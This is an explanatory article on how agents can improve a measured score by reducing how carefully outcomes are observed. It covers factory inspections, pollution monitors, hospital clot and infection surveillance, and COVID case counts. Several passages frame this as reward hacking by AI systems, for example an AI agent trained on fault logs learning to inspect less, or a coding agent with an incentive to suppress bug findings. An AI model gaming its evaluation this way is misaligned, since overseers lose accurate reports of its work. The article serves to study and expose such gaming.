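# Agents whose actions change how their own outcomes are measured

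## Two ways to improve a score: change the outcome or change the measurement

An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a city government or a computer program. People often judge an agent by a count of recorded outcomes, such as infections confirmed, faults logged or violations found. The count includes only what somebody looked for and found, so the agent can improve its score by changing what happens or by changing how hard anyone looks. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion ascertainment bias or surveillance bias. For example, a hospital that scans more of its patients for a complication tends to report more of it. The same problem occurs in artificial intelligence, where developers train systems by reinforcing behavior that raises a score, and the system being trained may influence what gets checked.

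Suppose a factory owner pays a maintenance agent to keep recorded faults low. The factory has 1,000 machines, of which 100 are faulty. Each month the agent inspects a random half of the machines, and an inspection always detects a fault, so the log shows about 50 faults. The owner wants that number to fall to 25. The agent can repair half of the faulty machines, leaving 50, of which the inspections will find about 25. Or it can repair nothing and inspect only a quarter of the machines, which will also find about 25. An owner who reads only the log cannot tell which the agent did.

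The *state* is what is true in the world, here that 100 machines are faulty. The *measured score* is the number the owner uses to judge the agent, and it depends only on recorded outcomes. *Observation intensity* is the amount of looking, here 500 inspections a month. The *ascertainment probability*, q, is the chance that a real fault is logged, here one half. Epidemiologists use a similar quantity, the ascertainment ratio, which *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* defines as reported cases divided by the true number of new infections. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever turns observations into a score, such as the owner with the log, a program, or another AI model.

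Many AI systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and comes to favor those that bring in more of a numerical signal, the *reward*. The maintenance agent's reward might be minus one for every fault in the log. Training changes the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. The book also separates the hidden state of the world from the agent's observations of it, which can be noisy or partial. In the factory, the owner also has a partial view, and the agent decides how much the owner sees.

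### The arithmetic of a recorded count

The expected number of recorded faults is a product:

M = N × θ × q

The measured score is M = Nθq, where N is the number of units (machines), θ is the true rate (the share of machines that are faulty) and q is the ascertainment probability (the chance that a faulty machine is counted). In the factory, M is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. Halving either θ or q lowers it to 25.

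Ecologists work with the same product when they count animals. *Partitioning Detectability Components in Populations Subject to Within-Season Temporary Emigration* treats each count as a binomial draw in which every animal at a site has some probability of being detected. The paper then splits that probability into the chance that the animal is available to be caught and the chance of catching it if it is. The factory's q splits in a similar way, because a fault is recorded only if the machine comes up for inspection, the inspector notices the fault, and somebody writes it down. An agent that wants a lower q can interfere with any of these steps, and making an inspection faster and sloppier works as well as canceling it.

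When N is fixed, an action can change M only by changing θ (the *state channel*) or q (the *detection channel*). One action can do both. For example, taking a gearbox apart reveals existing faults and occasionally causes a new one.

Real inspections also raise false alarms, which adds a term:

M = N × [θ × q + (1 − θ) × f]

where f is the chance that a sound machine ends up in the log as faulty. Say that one in fifty inspections of a sound machine goes wrong in this way. With half of the machines inspected, f is 0.01, and the 900 sound machines add 9 false entries to the 50 true ones, for a total of 59. Now compare the two strategies again. Repairing half of the faults brings the expected count down to 34.5, because the false alarms stay (there are even slightly more of them, since more machines are sound). Halving the inspections cuts both terms and gives 29.5. False alarms have tipped the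 balance toward looking less. The gap is wider at the extremes: a perfectly repaired factory still logs 10 faults a month, and a factory without inspections logs none.

For changes over time it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Leaving out false alarms and keeping N fixed,

ln(M₂/M₁) = ln(θ₂/θ₁) + ln(q₂/q₁)

so growth in the record is growth in the true rate plus growth in ascertainment. The terms can have opposite signs. If faults rise from 100 to 120 while the agent halves its inspections, the log falls from 50 to 30, and the owner congratulates the agent on a 40% improvement in a factory that has got worse.

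### Constant, drifting and controlled

A low q does not distort a comparison over time as long as it stays constant. The second term is then ln(1), which is zero, and the record grows exactly as fast as the state. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, relied on this to estimate how fast the epidemic was doubling from case counts known to be too low. Constant under-reporting multiplies every day's count by the same factor, so it does not change the exponential trend. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, tested this in a simulated epidemic where only one true case in ten got a test. When that fraction stayed constant, the confirmed cases gave an unbiased estimate of how many people each infected person infects.

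But a constant q cannot be determined from the record alone. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* shows this in its criticism of a method that uses reported cases to bound the number of hidden ones. If true infections multiply by λ in each reporting period, the method's upper bound on the ascertainment ratio is 1/(1 + λ). For an epidemic that grows by 20% per period, the bound is about 0.45, whether the authorities detect 90% of cases or 1%.

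Inferring a trend from a count therefore assumes that q stayed constant, and often it did not. *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander* uses raw counts to compare relative abundance, but notes that this requires detection to be constant on average and that amphibian surveys commonly violate this assumption. In simulations by Pitzer and colleagues, a steadily rising fraction of detected cases made the epidemic appear to spread faster than it did, and a falling fraction made it appear slower. Such drift distorts trends, but it happens without regard to anyone's score. When a laboratory runs short of reagents, for example, the error can go in either direction, and an analyst who learns of the shortage can allow for it.

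An agent that controls q is a worse case, because the error is then biased toward better scores. The agent tries things and keeps what improves the score, so if lowering q is easier than lowering θ, it ends up lowering q. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. In machine learning, the usual term is reward hacking. Developers cannot train on what they want directly, so they train on a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines hacking as what happens when optimization shifts a system toward outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective.

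A proxy can look sound before anything optimizes for it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a system produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In an ordinary sample, average quality is about 0.74, and a higher proxy score goes with higher quality because the third output rarely appears. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy score always picks the third output, and quality drops to 0.4. The same could easily happen with maintenance logs. Before anyone pays for short logs, a short log probably does mean a healthy factory, because hardly anybody has had a reason to skip inspections.

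Not every error in a proxy is dangerous. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the classic danger arises when some bad output earns a higher proxy reward than the best output does. The factory with false alarms meets that condition, since a neglected factory logs zero faults and a perfect one logs ten. Without false alarms, the two tie at zero, and the cost of repairs would presumably favor neglect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimizing the proxy strongly stays useful if very large values are more likely in the true goal than in the error, and can become harmful if the reverse is true. On this account, errors in detection look risky, because repairing the last few faults is hard, whereas an agent that sets its own inspection schedule can easily reduce q to zero.

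### Missing, false and staged records

Changing *whether* an outcome gets recorded is easy to confuse with two other ways of gaming a measurement: writing a false value into the record, and behaving well only while watched. There are well-documented cases of each in air pollution.

US states run many of the monitors used to judge whether they comply with federal air standards. Each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and the federal regulator ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that their air was like that of the other days. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors took fewer readings when local governments expected bad air, as shown by their public pollution alerts. At one monitor in Jersey City,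 the sampling rate fell by about a third on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Federal officials suggested to them that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance ahead of a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues doubt this, and point out that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks. Whatever the motive, the recorded average is too low even if every reading is correct, because the monitors took fewer readings on days when pollution was high.

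A false entry, unlike a missing one, records the outcome but gives the wrong number. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) tested the daily pollution figures that Chinese cities reported from 2001 to 2010. It found that about half of the cities had reported dubious levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometers across), with a break at the official cut-off suggesting manipulation. Counting missing days would not expose this, because a city can falsify its figures without leaving out any days.

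When behavior improves only under observation, the record is complete and accurate for the observed periods. Many US monitors of particulate pollution run one day in six, on a schedule the regulator publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellites to measure pollution on the other five days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and over 7% lower when the county had recently come close to the legal limit. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. The outcome did change briefly, because the air was cleaner on monitored days, but the regulator makes an error when it treats those days as typical of the rest.

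Filling in the gaps helps against missing readings, an independent second measurement helps against false ones, and unannounced checks help against staged ones. It is not always clear which problem a real case involves. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studied a Chinese reform that took pollution stations away from local governments and gave them to outside firms chosen by the central government. Local governments responded by giving the firms more contracts. After such contracts, according to the slides for the study, reported levels of fine particles fell by 6% while satellite measures did not change. This is good evidence that the record improved without the air getting cleaner, but either missing or false readings could have caused the gap. The theory of reward tampering often does not distinguish between the two. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in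 Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), for example, has a single category for improper influence on the information a reward function receives.

### Which way the incentive points

The maintenance agent gains from inspecting less because its score counts harms. If the owner instead rewards it for each fault *found*, the incentive reverses. The agent can now inspect all 1,000 machines and log 100 faults instead of 50, even though the factory hasn't changed. False alarms also earn a reward, and full inspection produces about 18 of them. Repairs earn nothing and leave fewer faults to find next month. An AI code reviewer whose reward rises with every bug it reports has the same incentive to find more, while a programming agent whose reward falls with every bug found in its code has an incentive to find fewer.

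Dividing the number of faults found by the number of inspections exposes an agent that simply inspects fewer machines at random, but not one that chooses which machines to inspect. When the agent halves its inspections at random, it finds 25 faults in 250 machines, and the rate is still 10%. But suppose that 200 of the machines are old and have 60 of the faults, while the 800 newer ones have the other 40. An agent that knows this can carry out its full 500 inspections on newer machines only, where one in twenty is faulty. It then finds 25 faults, a rate of 5%. Honestly repairing half the faults would have produced the same count and rate from the same number of inspections, so these figures can't be used to tell the two apart.

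Until 2016, US federal rules required most community water systems to notify residents when 5% of a month's samples tested positive for coliform bacteria, as The Journalist's Resource explains. Because the threshold was a rate, a utility could get below it without making the water cleaner, by testing more and adding clean samples. Three positives in 40 samples make 7.5%, but 25 more samples without a positive lower the rate to 4.6%. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling out*, examined monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 and found evidence of strategic oversampling, especially in the systems with the best chance of avoiding a violation that way. If the systems had taken only the legally required number of samples, a significant number of additional violations would have come to light.

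## How looking harder changes what is found: evidence from medicine

Hospitals differ widely in how often they test patients, and insurers record the tests they pay for, so medicine is a good place to measure how much the number of cases found depends on how often doctors test. Most of the doctors in these studies were not trying to manipulate their hospital's record. They ordered scans to find out whether patients had clots, and distorted the record as a side effect.

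### Kinds of ascertainment bias

*Surveillance bias*, or detection bias, arises when some patients get more tests or closer follow-up than others. *Ascertainment bias* also covers differences in how carefully people record the results. Kodadek and Haut (2016) use all three names interchangeably in *Screening and Diagnosis of VTE*, and the distinction usually doesn't matter.

*Verification bias* distorts estimates of a test's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a quick test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then order a definitive scan for everyone flagged, but for only one in ten of the others. The scans confirm the 80 flagged cases and find 2 of the 20 that the test missed. Among scanned patients, the quick test detects 98% of the sick (80 of 82) and clears 47% of the healthy (81 of 171). Among all patients, it detects 80%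 and clears 90%. A factory owner who mostly rechecks machines that the maintenance agent has reported as faulty will similarly overestimate the share of faults the agent detects.

*Observational intensity bias* comes from adjusting for how sick patients are. Fair comparisons of death rates or costs require this adjustment, and researchers often base it on recorded diagnoses. Where patients see doctors more often, they accumulate more diagnoses and look sicker on paper than equally healthy people elsewhere. The adjusted death rate will then be wrong even if every death is counted correctly.

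### Blood clots after surgery

A clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, can break loose and block an artery in the lung. Doctors call both the clot and the blockage venous thromboembolism. Many US hospitals publish their rate of these clots after surgery as a measure of quality. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, financially penalizes hospitals for some of them, as Kodadek and Haut explain.

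Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined Medicare claims for 954,926 discharges after 11 kinds of major operation at 2,786 hospitals. They grouped the hospitals into quartiles by how often each ordered scans that can reveal a clot. The lowest quartile averaged 32 scans per 1,000 patients and the highest averaged 167. The rate of recorded clots, adjusted for the patients' risk, rose with each quartile, from 5.0 per 1,000 in the lowest to 13.5 in the highest.

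The elasticity, meaning the percentage change in recorded clots that goes with a 1% change in scanning, follows from the two ends of the range:

ln(13.5 / 5.0) / ln(167 / 32) ≈ 0.99 / 1.65 ≈ 0.6

Hospitals that scan 10% more record about 6% more clots. The elasticity is below 1 because additional scans find fewer clots. The hospitals that scan least record one clot for about every 6 scans, while at the top of the range there is one more recorded clot for every 16 extra scans. If patients at the hospitals that scan least and most were equally prone to clots, the whole difference in recorded clots would come from q, the ascertainment probability, which would be 2.7 times higher at the hospitals that scan most. Since q cannot exceed 1, the hospitals that scan least would then record at most 37% of their clots (leaving false alarms aside).

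Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on structural features such as size and number of accreditations. Hospitals in the top quartile gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably than those in the bottom quartile (95.5% against 93.3% adherence), but they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who used the clot rate as a measure of quality would tend to choose a hospital with weaker credentials.

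A rival explanation is that sicker patients get more scans. A surgeon orders an ultrasound because a leg is swollen, so a hospital with more clots will do more scans even if every hospital is equally ready to order them. Large, well-accredited hospitals may also attract difficult cases. Adjusting for risk helps, but claims data probably do not capture everything a surgeon sees at the bedside.

Some evidence avoids this problem because the amount of scanning changed by rule. Kodadek and Haut describe a trauma center that introduced routine screening. Ultrasounds rose fourfold and recorded leg clots tenfold. It is hard to attribute this to sicker patients arriving just as the guideline took effect. On the other hand, clots grew faster than scans, so more scanning at the old yield cannot be the whole story. The guideline may have directed scans to the patients most at risk, or something else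 may have changed at the center. (Haut also worked on the 2013 study, so these are not wholly independent voices.)

Many clots go unnoticed unless doctors scan for them. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of trauma patients who had weekly ultrasounds, in which doctors had not suspected 86% of the leg clots found. A review of severe brain injuries, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, found clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors scanned only on clinical grounds, in 15.1% where everyone had an ultrasound on day seven, and in 20.7% with ultrasounds twice a week. The last two figures come from one group of patients each, but they fit the pattern. Differences in detection probably explain much of the gradient between hospitals, but the elasticity of 0.6 also reflects real differences between patients, and the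 hospital data cannot separate the two.

A clot that only a screening scan reveals may also matter less. According to the brain-injury review, routine screening consistently finds more leg clots without reducing clots in the lung, although Kodadek and Haut cite one group that reported fewer lung clots with screening. Treatment has risks too, because blood thinners can cause life-threatening bleeding. A hospital that scans less may therefore miss serious clots, trivial ones or both, and its clot rate improves in each case. Kodadek and Haut quote two other surgeons' summary of the incentive: "No screening, no DVT, no punishment" (DVT is a clot in a deep vein). Kodadek and Haut would prefer to judge hospitals partly on whether patients receive the recommended preventive treatment, a measure that a hospital cannot improve by scanning less.

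### Visits to the doctor and recorded illness

Risk adjustment is the standard way to account for one hospital having sicker patients than another, but it can also depend on how hard doctors look for illness. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, studied 5.15 million Medicare patients in 306 US regions. They treat the number of recorded diagnoses as the real burden of disease multiplied by the intensity of observation, the same structure as M = Nθq. They measured observation by the average number of doctor visits in the last six months of life, when patients everywhere are gravely ill. That average ranged from 10 visits in one region to 59 in another.

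Once Wennberg and colleagues allowed for age, sex and race, visit rates had no correlation with death rates. Visit rates did correlate strongly with recorded illness, and accounted for about half of its variation between regions. Adjusting death rates for recorded illness can therefore make regions less comparable. In the fifth of regions with the fewest visits, 51.0 of every 1,000 patients died in a year, compared with 50.0 in the fifth with the most. The researchers then adjusted for the Charlson index, a standard score built from 19 conditions that predict death. The rates became 56.3 and 46.4, so the regions with the most visits now seemed to have 18% lower mortality. Their patients had more recorded illness, so the adjustment made their doctors appear better at keeping patients alive.

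The researchers corrected for this by predicting each patient's illness score from the visit rate in the patient's region and keeping only the part that the visit rate did not explain. With the corrected Charlson index, the two death rates were 52.6 and 51.5. The corrected index also explained 21% of the regional variation in mortality, compared with 11% for the ordinary index, which had made regions look more different from one another.

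The rates for individual cities changed more. In Miami 51.6 patients per 1,000 died, compared with 43.4 in Minneapolis, and Miami's patients had almost three times as many visits. After adjustment by the score that Medicare uses to pay private insurers, Miami's rate dropped to 32.6 and Minneapolis's rose to 55.4, which reversed their ranking. The visit correction brought the rates to 47.3 and 51.1, which undid most of the change in the gap between the cities but left Minneapolis's rate higher.

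The correction assumes that visits reflect the supply of doctors and not the amount of disease. Equal death rates support this assumption but do not prove it, because a sicker region might need more visits, and those visits might prevent the extra deaths. A natural experiment that Wennberg and colleagues cite makes this alternative less likely. Medicare patients who moved to regions with more intensive care received more diagnoses than patients who moved to regions with less, yet mortality over the next three years was similar. The correction also cannot distinguish frequent observation from deliberate over-recording of diagnoses, which matters more once people have an incentive to over-record.

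In a follow-up study, *A population health approach to reducing observational intensity bias*, Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues (2014) built an index of illness from measures that don't depend on how often people see a doctor. It combined rates of smoking, obesity, hip fracture and stroke with a survey question about days of poor physical health. They avoided questions that depend on contact with doctors, such as whether a doctor had ever told the respondent they had diabetes. Hip fractures and strokes are easy to diagnose and almost always lead to a hospital stay, so nearly all of them are recorded wherever the patient lives. The index explained 65% of the regional variation in mortality, compared with 2% for Medicare's standard score. The 65% may overstate the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose its survey questions partly for their statistical power. A simple poverty rate, which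 involves no such choice, still explained 19%.

Medicare's score explained about half of the regional variation in spending, but very little once the researchers removed the effect of visits. The score had mostly reflected how much care people received, and places that deliver more care also spend more.

Diagnoses also bring in money in the Medicare Advantage program, where private insurers receive more for enrollees who look sicker. Insurers therefore have an incentive to find and record as many diagnoses as possible. This payment rule makes documented illness higher in these plans than in traditional Medicare, according to *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026). In 2024 the government began to phase in a scoring model that is meant to be harder to inflate. Applied to data from 2021, the new model gave risk scores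 5.8% lower than the old one, and the reduction varied widely between insurers.

### A shortage of blood-culture bottles

Comparisons between hospitals or regions cannot rule out real differences in health. Better evidence would come from a change in the amount of testing that had nothing to do with disease. COVID-19 testing often expanded in response to the epidemic, but a shortage of blood culture bottles in June 2024 came close to meeting this condition, because it was caused by supply problems at the company Becton Dickinson. To diagnose a bloodstream infection, nurses draw blood into these bottles, which contain growth medium, and laboratories wait for microbes to multiply. Guidelines recommend at least two sets of bottles per patient because one set misses many infections. *Short Supply-Driven Modifications to Blood Culture Practice and Their Clinical Impact* cites detection rates of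 73.2% for one set, 93.9% for two and 96.9% for three.

From June 26 to December 23, 2024, Penn Medicine in Philadelphia limited its doctors to one set per patient every 24 hours. Ladines-Lim, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction*, counted detected infections at two of its hospitals over two years. There were 2,987 episodes in 511,592 patient-days in the year before the restriction, 1,076 in 262,130 during it, and 1,328 in 279,384 in the six months after. Dividing the counts by the patient-days gives these rates per 1,000 patient-days:

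| Organisms found | Before | During | After | Change from before to during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 5.84 | 4.10 | 4.75 | −30% |
| Common skin bacteria | 1.97 | 1.13 | 1.40 | −43% |
| Gram-negative rods (such as *E. coli*) | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.31 | −17% |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* or *lugdunensis* | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | −8% |
| Streptococci | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −47% |
| Enterococci | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −1% |
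| Several groups together | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −56% |
| Anaerobes | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.22 | −50% |
| Fungi | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | +3% |

The number of detected infections fell by 30% and then partly recovered. A drop of that size is plausible, because going from two sets to one would by itself reduce detection by 22% on the figures above, and some patients had no culture at all. A related analysis of three Penn hospitals, *Single-Set Blood Culture Restriction During the 2024 National Blood Culture Bottle Shortage*, found that the proportion of stays with any culture fell by 37.7% when the restriction began and only partly rebounded afterward. That could explain why detected infections also stayed below their earlier level.

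The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Ladines-Lim and colleagues used regression to test whether each rate jumped or changed slope when the restriction began and when it ended. The overall drop was not statistically significant. Two declines were significant and matched the plotted data. Streptococci fell by about half at the start (rate ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.96), and gram-negative rods declined gradually while the restriction lasted (rate ratio 0.965 per time step, 0.936 to 0.995). Six other estimates were significant, but the researchers considered them artifacts. One was a sudden fall in *Staphylococcus* when the restriction ended, the opposite of what more testing should produce. The researchers may have been too strict with two others, which were rises in gram-negative rods and skin bacteria after the restriction, because both would be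 expected as testing resumed. But with so many estimates, a few will be significant by chance, and the streptococci result was barely significant.

A 30% drop in counts of this size is too large to be sampling noise, but the regression could not rule out that the rate was already falling, or that the mix of patients or the season contributed.

The mix of organisms changed as well. Detections of enterococci and fungi stayed about the same while those of streptococci and anaerobes fell by half, so the missed cases were not a random sample. Ladines-Lim and colleagues suggest that one set of bottles still detects infections that are persistent or put many microbes in the blood, but misses sparse or intermittent ones. Some mixed infections were probably recorded under a single organism, the only one that grew in the only sample. Because the losses were uneven, multiplying every count by the same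 factor would not recover the true counts. A hospital that chose its antibiotics from the 2024 record would have underestimated how common streptococci were.

About half of the drop came from common skin bacteria, which often get into the bottle when the nurse draws the blood. The study could not separate this contamination from infection. Excluding these bacteria, the rate fell by 23%, from 3.86 to 2.97. The shortage therefore kept both false entries and real infections out of the record, in unknown proportions.

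Restricting blood cultures may also have changed the patients' health, because doctors treat what they find. In the three-hospital analysis, the time to a patient's first culture rose by 72%, and antibiotics started later. The share of patients who died in the hospital or left for hospice care had been falling by 1.3% a week. It leveled off during the restriction, then resumed its decline. Among patients who had a culture, that share jumped by 38%, but the comparison is unreliable because doctors who ration tests keep them for the sickest patients. An earlier analysis of the same restriction, *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage* (Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues, 2026), found only a marginal effect on outcomes. Its data ended with the restriction, so they could not show whether the earlier trend returned. If the harm was real, testing less lowered the recorded count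 of infections while making patients worse off.

During the shortage of blood culture bottles, US health officials acknowledged that saving bottles could affect the infection measures behind hospitals' star ratings and some Medicare payments, according to *Blood Culture Bottle Shortage Enters Second Month* (2024), a post by HAP, Pennsylvania's hospital association.

### Fewer tests on purpose

Some hospitals deliberately take fewer blood cultures, a practice called *diagnostic stewardship*. The medical case for it is sound. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship* puts contamination at 10% to 30% of positive cultures, and a false positive can lead to needless antibiotics and a longer stay. But these programs often also aim to lower the number of reported infections from central lines, the catheters that deliver drugs into large veins. That number counts toward a hospital's ratings, and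 it depends on how much the hospital cultures. *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* describes a survey of 16 pediatric intensive care units in which units that cultured more aggressively reported more catheter infections.

A hypothetical hospital takes 1,000 cultures a year. They detect 30 real infections, and another 20 come back positive through contamination, so the hospital reports 50 infections. It then cuts 400 cultures. If it cuts only cultures from patients who have no infection, it still finds all 30 real cases, false positives from contamination fall to 12, and it reports 42. If it chooses less carefully and misses 6 real infections, it reports 36, so the careless program appears to perform better. The share of cultures that detect a real infection does not reveal the missed cases either, because it rises in both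 programs, from 3% to 5% in the careful one and to 4% in the careless one.

When reported infections fall after a hospital reduces testing, it can be hard to tell whether fewer infections occurred or fewer were detected. *Blood Culture Stewardship* (Besandre, McDougal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at the University of Texas Medical Branch that taught doctors when a bloodstream infection is likely and added guidance to the ordering software. Monthly culture orders fell from 2,896 to 1,909. Reported catheter infections fell from 43 in 2023 to 29 in 2024, but the teaching began only in September 2024, so most of that year came before it. The share of cultures showing a true infection rose from 20% to 23%, and the researchers conclude that they detected no fewer true infections. But 20% of 2,896 is 579 and 23% of 1,909 is 439, a 24% drop in true positives per month. Many of the lost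 positives may have been repeat cultures from patients with a known infection, in which case no infections were missed, but the published figures don't show whether this was so.

The program also cut the hospital system's orders from 145 to 95 per 1,000 patient-days. *Nudge to better care*, a German study of intensive care units, cites a recommended range of 100 to 200 culture sets per 1,000 patient-days. It argues that wards' infection rates should be compared only when how often each ward takes cultures is also considered.

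The evidence for stewardship is stronger where researchers also tracked patient outcomes. In a program across 14 pediatric intensive care units, described in the same review as the survey, cultures fell by 33%, catheter infections by 36%, and use of broad-spectrum antibiotics by 13%, and the researchers found no harm. If the units had been missing many serious infections, some of those children would probably have returned sicker or died, though a modest number of missed cases could have gone unnoticed. *Diagnostic Stewardship to Optimize Blood Culture* describes a pediatric cardiac unit that cut its cultures by 26% without any worrying change in deaths or length of stay. The unit's reported rate of catheter infections did not change, so the cultures it stopped taking had probably been finding very few infections, real or false.

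## COVID-19 case counts and the testing confound

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and newspapers tracked the virus by daily counts of confirmed cases, meaning people with a reported positive test. The amount of testing often changed as quickly as the epidemic did, so a rise in confirmed cases could come from more infections, more testing or both, a problem called the *testing confound*.

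### From an infection to a confirmed case

An infected person becomes a confirmed case only after several steps. The first is usually developing symptoms, because people who feel well rarely seek a test. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* (Wu, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) cites studies with broad testing in which 30% to 70% of those who tested positive had mild symptoms or none. The person then has to seek a test, but early in the pandemic Japan's government advised patients to stay at home for the first four days of illness (Zhang and Nishiura, 2023, *Estimating infection fatality risk and ascertainment bias of COVID-19 in Osaka, Japan*).

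To be counted as a case, an infected person also has to qualify for a test. Pitzer and colleagues recount that US authorities at first reserved tests for people who had traveled to certain countries or had contact with a known case. *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation* covers 544 people tested in the US between January 17 and February 29, 2020, of whom 36 were positive. Anyone who caught the virus in the US from a person not known to be infected would have had trouble getting tested and being included in that group.

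Someone who qualifies still needs a test to be available, and the first US test kits were flawed. By April 18, 2020, Rhode Island had carried out 31 tests per 1,000 residents and Kansas only 6, as Wu and colleagues calculated. Finally, the test has to detect the virus and somebody has to report the result. Together, the steps give

C = I × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆) + F

where C is the number of confirmed cases, I is the number of new infections and F is the number of false positives. The six probabilities are those of having symptoms, seeking a test, qualifying for one, getting one, testing positive and having the result reported, each among people who passed the earlier steps. Their product is q, the ascertainment probability. (Some people without symptoms get tested too, for example because a contact fell ill. A full model would add a separate chain for them.)

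Suppose that 60% of infected people develop symptoms, 50% of those seek a test, 60% of those qualify, and 70% of those get one. The test detects 85% of infections, and 95% of positive results reach the health department. No step loses more than half of the remaining infections, but together they leave only about 10% confirmed. If 10,000 people catch the virus in a week, about 1,020 become confirmed cases.

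The health department now relaxes its rules so that 90% of those who seek a test qualify, which raises q by half, to about 15%. Over the same period, weekly infections fall by 10%, to 9,000. Confirmed cases still rise by 35%, to about 1,370, because 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

False positives also increase with testing, even where nobody is infected. They were probably a small part of most counts based on PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. *Towards reduction in bias in epidemic curves due to outcome misclassification* (Burstyn, Goldstein and Gustafson, 2020) found early data from Alberta and Philadelphia compatible with almost no false positives. Rapid antigen tests could produce more of them. In July 2020, a clinic in Manchester, Vermont, found 65 positives with such a test, and 48 of those people then tested negative by PCR, according to a Boston Globe story summarized in KFF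 Health News' *Rise In U.S. Cases Far Surpasses Rise In Testing*. Local restaurants had already closed, and the town had canceled its farmers' market.

### How testing distorts growth rates

Epidemiologists use case counts to estimate how fast an epidemic is growing. If false positives are negligible, growth in the count equals growth in infections plus growth in q, as with the factory's log. If the changes in the example above took place over four weeks, infections would shrink by about 0.4% a day while q grew by about 1.4% a day, so cases would grow by about 1.1% a day. An analyst using case counts alone would conclude that infections were doubling every 65 days, when they were on course to halve in about six months.

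The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an epidemic grows when R is above 1. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend estimating it in real time by dividing today's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones:

R(t) = I(t) / Σ w(s) × I(t − s)

Here w(s) is the probability that s days pass between one person's infection and an infection that this person causes. Analysts have cases instead of infections, so each I becomes q × I. The estimate then equals

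R(t) × q(t) / q̄(t)

where q̄(t) is an average of q over the preceding days, weighted by how much the people infected on each day contribute to today's infections. A constant q cancels out, however low it is. If q has recently risen, today's q exceeds the average and the estimate is too high.

If infections are flat, so that R is 1, and q jumps overnight from 10% to 15%, the estimate of R on the first day is 1.5. When half of the weight in the weighted average of q falls on days after the jump, the average is 12.5% and the estimate is 1.2. When all of the weight falls on those days, the estimate returns to 1. Pitzer and colleagues assumed an average of 6.5 days between successive infections, which makes the error almost disappear within two weeks. Their simulations, which also included reporting delays, showed temporary errors of up to a factor of two after abrupt changes in testing rules.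 Gostic and colleagues suggest flagging estimates as potentially biased for a few weeks after any known change in how authorities collect the data.

A gradual expansion of testing causes a smaller error that lasts as long as the expansion. In the four-week example, the estimate is about 10% too high throughout, enough to turn a true R of 0.98 into an apparent 1.07. Once testing stabilizes, growth estimates are no longer inflated, but case counts still can't be compared directly with those from before the expansion, because the same number of infections now produces 50% more reported cases.

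Changes in reporting delays are harder to spot. When laboratories take longer to return results, some of today's cases move into next week's count, and the epidemic appears to slow. Pitzer and colleagues found that such a change biases estimates of R while leaving the share of positive tests roughly constant. This was a practical problem in July 2020, when US laboratories had long backlogs.

### How many infections the counts missed

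By April 18, 2020, the US had confirmed 721,245 cases. Wu and colleagues estimated that there had been 6,454,951 infections, nine times as many, which makes q about 11%. They attributed 86% of the difference to incomplete testing and the rest to test errors (the paper's results section gives 84%). They assigned plausible ranges to quantities such as the chance that someone with mild symptoms had been tested, then drew values from those ranges 10,000 times and calculated the number of infections each time.

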